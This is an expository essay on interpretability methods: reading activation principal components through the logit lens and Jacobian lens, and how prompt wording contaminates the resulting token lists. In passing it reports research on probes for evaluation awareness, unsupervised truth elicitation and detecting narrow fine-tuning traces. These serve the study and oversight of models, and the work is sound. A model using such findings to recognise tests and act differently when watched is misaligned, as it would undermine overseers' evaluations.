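*The Attribution Blind Spot* studies whether a model handles a passage differently if the passage was in its training data. The researchers ran each prompt with and without the passage, subtracted the activations at the last token, and computed the first principal component of the differences at each layer. In early layers, the component's top tokens were fragments of words. In late layers, they included "Unfortunately" and "regret" in Qwen, and "specific" and "exact" in Mistral.

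The paper labels the late-layer tokens "epistemic stance", which is a broad name for a group that includes "regret" and "exact", two words with little in common. The Qwen tokens may also have a simpler explanation. Late-layer activations at the last prompt token mostly carry information about the next word, and a model that has not received the passage it needs could be about to begin its reply with "Unfortunately".

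We should also be cautious about the apparent progression from fragments to whole words. The researchers computed a new component at each layer, and the projection works better in late layers. A direction with the same meaning at every layer could therefore project to fragments in early layers and whole words in late ones.

In Mistral, the fifth component was better than the first for the paper's purpose of separating passages in the training data from other passages. Its AUC was 0.138 higher, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

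The Gemma study repeated an earlier analysis of emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using stories of the same design, so we can compare the two models directly. These vectors are differences between averages, not principal components, but they are projected onto the vocabulary in the same way. In Claude, the top five tokens for "guilty" were "guilt", "conscience", "guilty", "shame" and "blamed". In Gemma, they were "guilt", "carteles" (Spanish for "posters"), "irée", an uncommon Korean syllable and "etl". For "loving", the top tokens included "treasure" and "loved" in Claude, and "goofy", "tenderness" and a rare Chinese character in Gemma.

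The reason for the difference is unclear, because the models come from different companies and only Claude was trained as an assistant. But the Gemma vectors are clearly about emotion, because their main axis correlates at 0.72 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. A researcher who saw only the five tokens for "guilty", without the label, might well have discarded a meaningful direction.

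To find where the lists become legible, the study recorded the rank of each emotion's own word among all 256,000 tokens, this time with the final normalisation included. The median rank improved sharply, from about 23,700 at layer 22 to 5,400 at layer 23 and 3,900 at layer 24, but this is still far outside the top ten tokens that a list would show.

### Correcting for the layers in between

Multiplying an intermediate direction by W_U treats the remaining layers as if they leave it unchanged. This assumption is reasonable near the end of the network and gets worse in earlier layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* describes the original method, the logit lens, as useful but often brittle, and replaces it with one that trains a correction for each layer to match the model's final predictions.

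The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in July 2026, uses a different correction. It estimates what the later layers would do to a small change in the activation. A Jacobian is a table of such effects: each entry is the amount by which one number in the final activation changes when one number in the earlier activation increases slightly. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers compute this table for many cases and average the results:

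J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the final activation at the same token or a later one. The average runs over both token positions and over a thousand prompts that resemble ordinary training text. To read a component from layer ℓ, a researcher would replace W_U v with

W_U J_ℓ v

and sort the scores as before. If J_ℓ leaves every vector unchanged, this is the original logit lens.

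A direction's effect in a single prompt depends on how the model uses it there. Averaging over a thousand prompts is meant to isolate the words that the direction tends to promote.

In one example from the paper, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top J-lens token was "orange" across a range of layers, although "orange" appeared in neither the instruction nor the sentence. In the last few layers, the top token became "edly", the rest of "crookedly". Late layers may therefore be the wrong place to look for an abstract concept, even though their token lists are often the cleanest.

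The paper reports that the J-lens and the logit lens agree closely in the last several layers. At earlier depths, the J-lens gives readable output where the logit lens doesn't, though in roughly the first third of the network the J-lens is noisy too. The researchers still consider the logit lens quite useful. They find the tuned lens less useful than either because it tends to show the model's final answer early and miss the intermediate steps.

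Taking the highest-scoring tokens can produce a list full of near-duplicates. To avoid this, they also look for a small set of J-lens vectors, typically no more than 25, that together best approximate the activation. Once "anxiety" is in the set, "Anxiety" adds little, so it is usually left out.

This decomposition estimates how much of a vector is readable. For vectors representing single concepts, the part built from J-lens vectors accounted for a median of only 6 to 7% of the variance, yet it had most of the effect on the model's reports. In one test, the model picked an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. The researchers swapped the chosen item's vector with another item's. The new item reached the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped only the readable parts, compared with 5% when they swapped only the remainder.

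For whole activations, the readable part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance, and PCA does not favor that part. A leading component could easily consist mostly of variation that tokens describe poorly, and its top ten tokens would then describe only a minor part of it.

A better lens does not solve the problem of words from the prompt either. In the experiments with instructions such as "think about citrus fruits", mentioning a concept sometimes made it appear in the J-lens readout almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it did.

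The J-lens also requires researchers to choose the text used to compute the average. *Sparse Readout Prism* shows that two lenses fitted on different text can give different tokens for the same activations, even if the lenses are otherwise identical. Gurnee and colleagues found that their qualitative results were robust to the number of prompts, but changing the kind of text would be a more demanding test.

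### The GPT-2 replication

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, by a self-described beginner, compares the J-lens with the logit lens on two small versions of GPT-2. The test recorded the rank each lens gave to the model's most likely next token on 60 new prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers of the smallest GPT-2 and at 22 of 23 layers of the next size up. At the remaining layer, the ranks were 220 and 221. The J-lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five places ahead, a task that should have suited it.

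This is fairly weak evidence against the J-lens in larger models. The author computed the average from 30 prompts, and later from 150, while Anthropic used a thousand. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, as the author acknowledges. A method for finding words a model might produce in many contexts also need not be the best at identifying the next word in one context.

The more useful results for naming components show two ways a token list can mislead. The first is by favoring common tokens. Both lenses in the test included a fixed bonus for each token that correlated at 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency, so commas and spaces ranked high almost regardless of the activation. Removing the bonus worsened the median rank of the correct token at the earliest layer from 43 to 910 under the logit lens, and from 2,759 to 40,992 under the J-lens.

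A component's projection contains no such bonus, because W_U v has no fixed term. But a component may still align with a direction that separates common tokens from rare ones. One end of its list would then fill with punctuation and articles, and the other with obscure fragments. This might explain some of the code tokens in the sycophancy components, which would be easy to check by comparing token frequencies at the two ends.

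The other problem came from outlier dimensions, a few positions in the activation vector where the numbers are far larger than elsewhere. When the author kept only the largest 1% of the entries in J_ℓ, the J-lens won at 7 of 11 layers. The remaining entries belonged to two of GPT-2's known outlier dimensions, and the simplified lens had won by predicting common tokens whatever the prompt. Only nine different tokens came first across the 60 prompts, and all of them were filler.

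The same dimensions can also distort PCA, because a dimension with very large values can have a very large variance. The squares of the d numbers in v add up to one, so you can easily check whether one or two dimensions account for most of the total. If they do, the top tokens are mainly those whose rows have large entries in those dimensions. Comparing the lists for different components also helps, since a token that ranks near the top for several unrelated components is unlikely to be a good name for any of them.

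## How words in the prompt get into a component

A prompt word can appear among a component's top tokens only if it affects the activations and its effect varies from prompt to prompt, because centring removes anything constant. At least five things can produce such an effect: the topic of the prompts, the token at the position where the activations are read, earlier words that attention copies forward, words the model is about to repeat, and words it has already written. They often act together.

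### Topic and format

Prompts about rivers and prompts about bicycles share few content words, and this difference affects the activations at almost every later token. Topic can therefore account for most of the variance, in which case the leading components track topic. In the experiments in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026), the task and the current token together accounted for most of the variance in activations once the context was long.

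The largest difference may also be in format. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) removed the top component at one layer of LLaMA-7B-Chat while the model answered multiple-choice questions. The model then answered directly instead of using its usual response format, which suggests the component mostly reflected formatting.

Banning a topic's obvious words removes surprisingly little of its vocabulary. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) used short stories about twelve emotions, written by a language model that was told never to name the emotion or use a direct synonym. Barenholtz represented each story by averaging static word vectors, which give a word the same numbers in every sentence. These averages separated each emotion from the others with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88 and picked the right emotion out of twelve 41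 to 51% of the time. The test used no language-model activations, so the stories' vocabulary alone was enough to tell them apart.

The content of pictures can also get into a vector. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) built emotion vectors from images and projected them onto the vocabulary. In one model, Qwen3-VL, the anger vector promoted tokens for a suit and for family roles, which presumably describe the people in the pictures.

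### The token at the reading position

Much of the computation in a model's early layers processes the current token, so two prompts that end in different words have different activations at the last token, even if the words mean nearly the same thing. In Tuomi's comparison of reading a novel with watching a lecture, the token lists show how different last words can obscure the difference in context.

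When both prompts ended in "dull", the lists were readable by layer 4, with "novels" and "literary" at one end and "seminar" and "attendees" at the other. When one prompt ended in "dull" and the other in "boring", "readers" and "video" appeared only in the last three layers, 30 to 32, and even there were mixed with word endings.

The mismatch didn't remove the context from the activations. If we write N and L for novel and lecture, and d and b for the final word, then

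N_d − L_b = (N_d − L_d) + (L_d − L_b)

The first bracket is still the full readable difference from the matched prompts. The second is the much longer difference between "dull" and "boring". If the two parts are roughly at right angles, the layer 1 lengths given earlier (3 to 5 matched, 30 mismatched) imply that the context makes up only about 1 to 3% of the squared length.

This problem is smaller in chat models when researchers read activations at the last prompt token, because the chat template ends every prompt with the same tokens. The problem returns if they read activations at the last word of the user's message or average them over the message.

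### Words copied from earlier in the prompt

Earlier words can still affect a component when the prompts end in the same token, because attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones. In the comparison of "The hot dog was" with "The cold dog was", the top tokens at "was" in layer 1 were "hot" and "fiery", although "hot" is two tokens earlier.

Tuomi traced how the food meaning moved between positions by replacing activations from the "hot dog" prompt with those from the "cold dog" prompt, one position at a time. The model originally gave food words a next-token probability of 0.16. Replacing the activation at "hot" in layer 2 barely changed this (0.13), but replacing the one at "dog" reduced it to 0.00, because attention had already copied the information from "hot" to "dog". An attention head in layer 5 then passed the food meaning to "was", where the top tokens eventually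 included "delicious". The top tokens at a single position therefore changed across layers from a word in the prompt to a word the model had supplied, so the choice of layer affects how much of a list comes from the prompt.

Some copied words persist almost to the end of the network. Tuomi gave Phi-2 an unfinished sentence about a fictional inventor, Ludvig von Vogelkirche, that ended with "invented the". At layer 28, the top tokens were pieces of the name, such as "Vog" and "von". The model went on to write "first practical electric motor", so those tokens weren't its prediction for the next word.

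Activations can preserve much of the prompt. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to reconstruct prompts from Llama 3.1 8B's activations, then gave only the reconstructed text to a language model. For most types of factual question, such as what currency a country uses, the language model answered about as well as a system trained to read the activations directly. A fluent description of an activation may therefore do little more than restate the prompt.

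Averaging activations over many questions reduces the effect of content that varies between them. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) averages for this reason, since the activation at the final prompt token also reflects what each question is about. But averaging can't remove the effect of a word that every prompt in a group contains.

### Words the model is about to repeat

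Replies often open with a word from the question. For example, a model asked "What is photosynthesis?" may well begin with "Photosynthesis". At the last prompt token, that word can rank high simply because the model is about to write it.

With Tuomi's real inventors, this can be hard to separate from copying. Phi-2 continues "Nikola Tesla, born in 1856, invented the" with "Tesla coil", and the top tokens at "the" include "Tesla" and "alternating". "Tesla" could reflect the name in the prompt, the predicted next word, or both. "Alternating" is not in the prompt, so the model must have supplied it, perhaps as the start of another possible continuation ("the alternating current motor").

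The obvious check is to look at the model's next-token probabilities. In *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) also estimated which prompt words were responsible for a prediction. One version of their method projects the final activation at every prompt token and records how each additional word changes the gap in probability between two candidate next tokens. In their example, the word "those" was the main reason the model gave "guys" a higher probability than "guy". This method could show whether a prompt word raises the probability of its own repetition, but not how much of a component from the middle of the network comes from that prediction.

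### Words the model has already written

A language model generates one token at a time and adds each one to its input. If its answer begins with "I am a language model trained on text", every later activation can reflect the words "language", "model" and "trained". A component fitted to activations on response tokens may have these words among its top tokens, even if none appeared in the researcher's prompts.

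Words the model wrote earlier are evidence about the model, but they may be represented in its activations only because they are now part of its input. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, excludes such evidence from tests of introspection by requiring that an internal state influence the model's report without passing through its earlier output. For example, a model steered towards a topic might, after a few sentences, identify its fixation on that topic from the text it had already written.

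Dadfar found that when models examined themselves, their use of words such as "loop" and "mirror" corresponded to measurable patterns in their activations. For instance, "loop" went with autocorrelation, meaning the activations resembled their own earlier values. The same words showed no such correspondence in other contexts, which is evidence against the simplest explanation, that the words themselves produce the patterns. But the surrounding text also differed between contexts, and during self-examination the model had written much of it.

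In a single exchange, reading the activations at the last prompt token removes this influence, because the model hasn't written anything yet. In a longer conversation, the prompt includes the model's earlier replies, which can still influence the activations.

### Why the wording can determine the name

A constructed example shows how prompt wording can dominate a component that also reflects something about the model. Let u be a unit direction for the wording of the prompts, and let v be a unit direction, at right angles to u, for the model's mode of processing, such as describing itself rather than something else. (Here v is not the component, as it was in earlier sections.) Two groups of prompts, equal in size, have average activations at +(3u + v) and −(3u + v), and the noise has the same variance, σ², in every direction. The covariance matrix is then

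C = σ²I + (3u + v)(3u + v)ᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. The direction of greatest variance runs straight through the two averages:

first component = (3u + v)/√10

Along this component, the two groups' averages are at +√10 and −√10, so they are 2√10, or about 6.32, apart. If σ is 1, that is more than six standard deviations, and new prompts written in the same way will separate just as well.

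But u accounts for 9/10 of the component's squared length and v for only 1/10. The vocabulary projection has the same imbalance:

W_U(3u + v)/√10 ≈ 0.95·W_U u + 0.32·W_U v

A token related to the wording therefore gets three times the weight of a token related to the processing. With Phi-2's visibility threshold of 0.89%, a token needs a cosine of about 0.10 with u to stand out if it is aligned only with u, and about 0.30 with v if it is aligned only with v. "Delicious", the clearest token in the hot dog example, had a cosine of about 0.14 with the difference it described, which would be enough for u but not for v. So the top tokens would mostly be related to u.

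The other components don't help separate wording from processing. Every direction at right angles to the first has the same variance, σ², so PCA's choice among them is arbitrary. Subtracting one group average from the other gives the same mixture, 3u + v. Wording and processing always change together in these prompts, so a researcher can't tell from the activations alone which part is which. She needs prompts that vary one without the other. If both groups had the same wording, for example, they would still be 2 apart along v.

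The ratio of 3 to 1 is invented, but it isn't extreme. At layer 1, changing "dull" to "boring" had more than three times as much effect as the whole context.

### Distracting words take over unsupervised methods

Some researchers hoped to find out what a model knows by looking for a "truth" direction in its activations without using labels. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that these methods could easily find something other than truth. They tested PCA, k-means clustering, and contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a direction that gives opposite answers to a claim and its negation.

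In one experiment, researchers gave DeepMind's Chinchilla-70B each film review twice, once with a claim that the review was positive and once with a claim that it was negative. They subtracted one activation from the other, ran PCA on the differences, and classified the reviews by their sign along the first component. With ordinary prompts, this recovered the sentiment of the reviews well. Then they added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on sentiment fell to chance, 50%, and the component separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead. K-means gave the same result, as did CCS in many runs.

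Subtraction didn't protect PCA from the final word, even though both prompts in a pair shared it, because subtraction cancels only what the word contributes regardless of the claim. Changing "positive" to "negative" must have had a different effect in prompts ending in "Banana" than in prompts ending in "Shed", and PCA found that difference.

In a more realistic version, the prompt stated a character's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", again chosen at random. All three methods then predicted Alice's opinion and ignored the review. "Alice's opinion" would be a natural name for this component, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that it might only reflect whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the claim, which would also fit the results.

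PCA was more robust when the prompt only implied Alice's view. Examples in the prompt showed her answering incorrectly whenever a text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. PCA still classified these texts accurately, while almost half of the CCS runs followed Alice's answers.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed correcting for this by averaging the two activations in each pair, grouping the pairs by these averages, and normalising each group separately before looking for a direction. This should remove a difference such as "Banana" versus "Shed" if the groups separate the pairs by that difference.

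Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found that the problem persists. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, they tested PCA and other methods on Llama 3.1 8B, using correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one solution, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding punctuation changed most results by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2. On a set of political statements, nearly every method sorted the statements by political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. The exceptions combined the scores from many principal components, but this did not help reliably elsewhere. They also tried cluster normalisation on some of the data and concluded that it did not change the overall results.

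Their results also show that some differences in wording matter much more than others. In a test in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), the "better" poem in each pair was always the one that mentioned the sun, but an unsupervised method based on the model's own judgements did no better than guessing. The method does not use PCA, so this is only indirect evidence about components. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a word will dominate a component just because it differs between two groups.

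### Concept vectors from prompts that name the concept

Researchers sometimes put the name in the prompt deliberately. *Small Models Can Introspect, Too* (vgel.me) builds a "cat" vector for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B by pairing "Please talk about cat" with "Please talk about anything". Both prompts continue with the same fragment of a reply, taken from a standard list, and PCA on the activations gives the vector.

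The shared fragment makes the token at the reading position the same in both prompts, so the difference comes from "cat" versus "anything" and whatever follows from that. If "cat" appeared among this vector's top tokens, that would confirm that the method worked, but we would learn nothing new about the model. The vector may also include the difference between a specific request and an open one.

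Prompts of this kind are common in research on introspection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses "Tell me about" followed by each of 500 concepts, and subtracts the average activation for 100 unrelated words. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) uses "Here is a word:" and reads the activations at the word itself, where they most directly reflect the current token.

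Steering gives some evidence that the vectors contain more than a record of the word. With the "bread" vector added, Qwen said it was thinking about "delicious, fluffy, and perhaps slightly indulgent thoughts about bread". It wrote "delicious" and "fluffy" before "bread", so they can't be a response to having just written "bread". But steering can also work with a vector that partly depends on the prompt format. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that different types of prompt produced vectors with different directions, all of which had the intended effect on average.

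vgel.me also gives an example of prompt words crowding out the concept. The author added the "cat" vector while the model read a long prompt that included the abstract of an Anthropic paper on introspection, and then asked what the injected thought was. The probability of "cat" reached only about 0.5%. The tokens that gained probability were mostly words such as "inject", "concept" and "thought", and they also included "Anthrop", the beginning of the company's name.

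### When a prompt word belongs in the name

A top token's presence in the prompts is not enough reason to discard it. People usually mention what they want a model to work on, so a word can be in the prompt and also describe what the model is processing.

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) describes attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B whose output projects to words for the task. For "The capital city of Japan is", some heads give words like "cities". Since "city" is in the prompt, a strict rule against overlap would reject this as copying. But "city" was also among the top tokens in Phi-2 for Tuomi's prompt, "The capital of Japan", which doesn't contain the word. This shows that a model can produce the word without copying it from the prompt, though it doesn't settle what the Llama heads do, because the model and the kind of readout were different.

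The emotion vectors from Claude Sonnet 4.5 are another example, because they came from stories full of emotional vocabulary. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) accept in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* that the vectors probably retain some unwanted features of the stories. To test whether the vectors track more than vocabulary, they gave Claude the message "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" and varied only the number, from safe to dangerous doses. The emotion readings changed with the dose. Barenholtz points out that averaged word vectors can't address this test, and considers it one of the most likely places to find evidence about the model itself.

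A name can be wrong even when the top tokens don't overlap with the words in the prompt. The stories Barenholtz analysed didn't name their emotions, but their other words were enough to identify many of those emotions. A component fitted to activations from such stories could have "grief" among its top tokens because the stories mention funerals and tears, even if none of them contain the word "grief".

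## Removing prompt content to find where the vocabulary comes from

To test whether words in the prompts supplied a component's top tokens, a researcher can change those words, refit the component by computing it again from activations on the changed prompts, and check whether the list of tokens changes. Without refitting, the list can't change, because W_U v doesn't depend on which prompts the model is reading.

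Prompt-content ablation changes only the model's input, whereas "ablation" in interpretability usually means removing something inside the model, such as a layer's output. The researcher removes or replaces chosen words in the prompt, runs the same model on the result, and can then carry out two tests.

In test A, she keeps the old component and measures the new activations along it, so the test produces no new token list. If the gap between her two groups of prompts shrinks, the component was responding to something she removed.

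In test B, she refits the component and compares it with the old one, first by cosine similarity, ignoring the sign, and then by top tokens. Only test B gives direct evidence about the vocabulary.

### Both tests on the constructed example

In the constructed example from the previous section, the groups have average activations at ±(3u + v), where u is the direction for wording and v the direction for processing. Along the first component, (3u + v)/√10, they are 6.32 apart. Suppose the researcher now gives both groups the same wording, so that their averages move to ±v. Test A gives

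2v · (3u + v)/√10 = 2/√10 ≈ 0.63

The separation has fallen by 90%, but the groups are still 2 apart along v. The old component captures only 0.63 of that distance. The drop therefore doesn't show that the model's distinction between the two kinds of processing is weak, or that the ablation damaged it.

In test B, the covariance matrix is now σ²I + vvᵀ, and refitting finds v if there is enough data. The groups are 2 apart along v, which is about 72 degrees from the old component (cosine 1/√10, or 0.32). A token aligned only with v now clears Phi-2's visibility threshold at a cosine of about 0.10, down from 0.30, so the token list may include words for the processing that the prompt's wording had kept off it.

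Test A also needs enough prompts. With σ = 1 and 100 independent prompts in each group, the standard error of the separation is about 0.14, so 0.63 is clearly above zero. With ten prompts in each group, it is about 0.45, so the researcher could easily conclude that no separation remained.

### Ways of removing content

Deleting the suspect words is the simplest method, but it moves every later token to an earlier position, which can change the activations by itself.

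Deleting the first word is riskier still, because the activation at the first token is very large. Tuomi lowercased only the first letter of "The cold dog was" and still compared it with "The hot dog was". At layer 20, the cosine between the resulting activation difference and a cleaner version of the same contrast fell from 0.85 to 0.64, and the best food word dropped from rank 3 to rank 12. The food words recovered by layer 24. A researcher who saw the same drop after deleting an opening word might well attribute the drop to the word's meaning.

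Neutral filler of equal length avoids the problem of position. But filler has its own content, which becomes a new difference between the groups if only one of them receives it. The filler's style also matters. Tuomi reports that the average of English prose sentences is a cleaner baseline for a prose prompt than the average of arbitrary web text, which includes code and lists.

Deleting prompt content or replacing it with filler can also remove the task. If "Describe yourself" becomes "Describe the object", the prompt is no longer about the model. The separation should then shrink whether the component depends on the word or on the processing.

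Paraphrasing changes the prompt's words but keeps the task. For instance, "Describe yourself" becomes "Describe the system answering this message". But the new words are often related to the old ones, and their rows in W_U may be similar. Paraphrasing can also add content by accident. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, had a language model rewrite ordinary user requests in the format of benchmark questions, to see whether a probe for evaluation awareness would mistake them for tests. Some of the multiple-choice rewrites had answers already filled in, which hid much of the effect. The probe classified 55 to 70% of them as tests before Devbunova removed these answers, and 94 to 95% afterwards.

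Translating a prompt replaces nearly all its words and keeps the request, but it can also change the direction extracted from the activations. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) studied the assistant axis of Lu and colleagues, which runs from role-played characters to a model's default behaviour. They extracted it separately in 31 languages from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. The axis is a difference between averages, so refitting it in each language did not involve PCA. The cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili.

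The similarity depended strongly on how common each language is on the web, averaging 0.846 for the most common languages and 0.577 for the least common. The model also fully played the assigned character in 82% of responses in the most common languages, but in only 38% in the least common. A researcher who translated her prompts into Swahili and found a cosine of 0.4 couldn't tell how much of the change came from removing the English words, so Spanish would be a better choice.

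Translation also removes less of a prompt's content than it seems to, because the model may represent a Spanish word partly through its English equivalent. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes an "English-centric bottleneck" seen in vocabulary projections from models working in several languages. When Yoo and colleagues broke each axis down into Jacobian-lens vectors, the first vector was the one for "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 of the 31 languages. If "self" remains a top token after translation into Spanish, the component doesn't depend on the English spelling, but the Spanish prompts may still have supplied the word.

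The opposite approach keeps the words and changes the task. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this with learned features that respond more to step-by-step reasoning than to other text. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features with the largest difference and inserted a few of the tokens each feature responds to most into ordinary web text. Between 45% and 90% of the features responded.

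Those percentages include small effects, and they count the strongest response across several ways of inserting the tokens. In the 14 combinations that the paper's main text breaks down, 23 to 66 features out of 100 showed a large effect (a Cohen's d of at least 0.8). Even the lower figures are a reason to doubt names based on the contrast alone.

Ma and colleagues then examined 248 features that hadn't responded to inserted tokens. For each feature, they used a language model to search for unrelated text that activated it and for paraphrases of reasoning that barely activated it. None of the 248 met their criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. The test was strict. The search had up to ten rounds per feature and needed only a few counterexamples, so a feature that follows reasoning imperfectly could fail.

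Placing the same words in an unrelated task can also overstate the effect of wording, because mentioning them may trigger some of the processing that the researcher wants to exclude. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, even an instruction to ignore a concept sometimes made it appear in the readout.

### Varying wording and task separately

Since each method changes more than the chosen words, a good design varies wording and task independently. In the constructed example, this requires four kinds of prompt. The researcher needs reflexive wording about the model ("Describe yourself"), reflexive wording about something else ("Describe how a cat washes itself"), plain wording about the model, and plain wording about something else. If the effects simply add, the averages along the old component are:

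| | About the model | About something else |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexive wording | 3.16 | 2.53 |
| Plain wording | −2.53 | −3.16 |

The wording effect is the difference between the row averages, 5.69. The processing effect is the difference between the column averages, 0.63. They add up to the 6.32 from the original comparison, which used only the top-left and bottom-right cells.

The effects may not add in real activations. For example, reflexive wording might matter only when the prompt is about the model. The same table would show this, because the gap between the columns would differ between the two rows.

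Refitting on all four kinds of prompt also separates the two directions. With equal numbers of prompts in each cell, wording adds 9 to the variance along u and processing adds 1 along v, so the first component is u and the second is v. This works because the two variances are far apart. If they are nearly equal, the researcher should instead use the difference between the row averages and the difference between the column averages.

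Devbunova's study uses this crossed design, varying context (a test or an ordinary request) and format (a benchmark question or free-form text). The first row below shows results for Llama 3.1 8B from the usual probe, trained to distinguish benchmark tests from casual requests. The second row shows results from a probe trained on all four kinds of prompt. The figures are the percentages of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

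| Training prompts | Benchmark-format test | Casual-format test | Casual request | Request in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two kinds | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four kinds | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

Using the same averaging as in the constructed example, format moved the usual probe by about 97 percentage points and context moved it by about 2. After the probe was trained on all four kinds, format moved it by about 3 points and context by about 96.

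Neither length nor a formal tone can explain the first result. Devbunova matched the lengths of the two original training sets, and when the language model rewrote the casual requests in academic prose without changing their structure, the usual probe still classified almost none of them as tests.

The second result is less convincing as evidence that the model represents being tested. Both sets of ordinary requests came from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations, while the tests came from other datasets. The "casual tests" were opening turns from a dialogue dataset called MuTual, which may not look much like tests. The probe may therefore have learned to recognise ShareGPT text. Crossing two factors separates their effects from each other, but a third factor, here the source dataset, can still vary with one of them.

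### How much change counts

A refitted component will differ somewhat from the old one even if the removed words were irrelevant, so the researcher needs to know how much two fits differ when the kind of prompt stays the same. Yoo and colleagues measured this for their axes and found a cosine of 0.969 between two independent English runs and 0.886 between two Swahili runs. By that standard, a cosine of 0.89 between the old and refitted components would be ordinary variation in Swahili but a real change in English.

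It also helps to remove an equal number of words unrelated to the label, such as adjectives in the descriptions of bicycles and rivers. If this reduces the separation as much as removing "yourself" does, the reduction is not specific to "yourself".

A high cosine does not guarantee that the tokens have survived. Suppose that "self" has a cosine of 0.10 with the old component, enough to stand out in Phi-2. Removing the part of the component that lies along the row for "self" leaves a direction whose cosine with the old one is

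√(1 − 0.10²) ≈ 0.995

So a component can lose a top token while its direction hardly changes. The 0.995 is higher than the agreement between the two English runs. Researchers should also compare the token lists, after first checking how much the lists from two ordinary fits overlap.

Assuming that the ablation changed only what the researcher meant it to change, the possible outcomes are:

| Test A: separation along the old component | Test B: refitted component | What she can conclude |
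|---|---|---|
| Still large | Same direction, same tokens | The tokens don't depend on the removed words. They may depend on content that remains. |
| Still large | Similar direction, different tokens | The distinction survives, but the old name depended on the removed words. |
| Still large | Different direction | Something else now varies more. The old distinction may be in a lower component. |
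| Small | New direction that separates the groups | The old component mostly measured the removed content. The new one needs its own name and its own tests. |
| Small | Same direction, same tokens | The component follows variation within the groups, such as topic, and no longer the contrast between them. |
| Small | No component separates the groups | The old component depended on the removed content. Whether another distinction remains is still open. |

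In the constructed example, the old separation becomes small and a new direction separates the groups. The researcher should drop the old label, but the new direction is worth studying.

### Words that never appeared in the prompt

If a researcher removes "yourself" and "itself" from every prompt, refits the components, and still finds "self" near the top, she has ruled out direct copying but has not shown that the model generated the word independently of the prompt wording. The words "own", "me" and "introspect" could all produce a direction that scores "self" highly. A prompt can also imply a topic without using any of its usual words.

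One of Anthropic's experiments shows how this can happen. The model was given the same passage after one of two questions. When asked for the next word, it supplied an adjective, but "adjective" did not appear in the Jacobian-lens readout. When it was asked what part of speech the next word would be, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the passage. The second question doesn't contain the word "adjective", but it makes the word an obvious answer. The readout reflects some computation by the model, which had to select "adjective" over "noun", but it also depends heavily on the question's wording.

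Removing content in stages is therefore better, starting with the token itself, then its synonyms and close relatives, and then as much of the topic as the task allows. Barenholtz's method from the previous section can check each stage. If averaged static word vectors still separate the groups, the remaining vocabulary is enough to tell them apart, and the ablation isn't finished. Dadfar's self-examination prompt contains none of the words the study tracks, but this completes only the first stage.

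The clearest case is a readout about a topic unrelated to the text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) obtained such readouts in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They studied 33 models that had been fine-tuned (trained further) on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, then subtracted one model's average activations from the other's at each of the first five tokens.

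They read these differences with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a prompt made of repeated tokens and records what the model predicts next. Patchscope worked better. Depending on the model, 20 to 80% of its top 20 tokens at the best of the five positions were relevant to the fine-tuning topic. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, the tokens included "cat" and "kitty".

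The web text can't have supplied these words, because both models were given the same text and it was unrelated to the topic. The relevance scores are probably somewhat too high, since the grading model was given the topic and the researchers report the score at the best position. But a second test supports the result. An AI agent that had the readouts and could send five prompts to the models identified the broad topic for 91% of the models. An agent without the readouts did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

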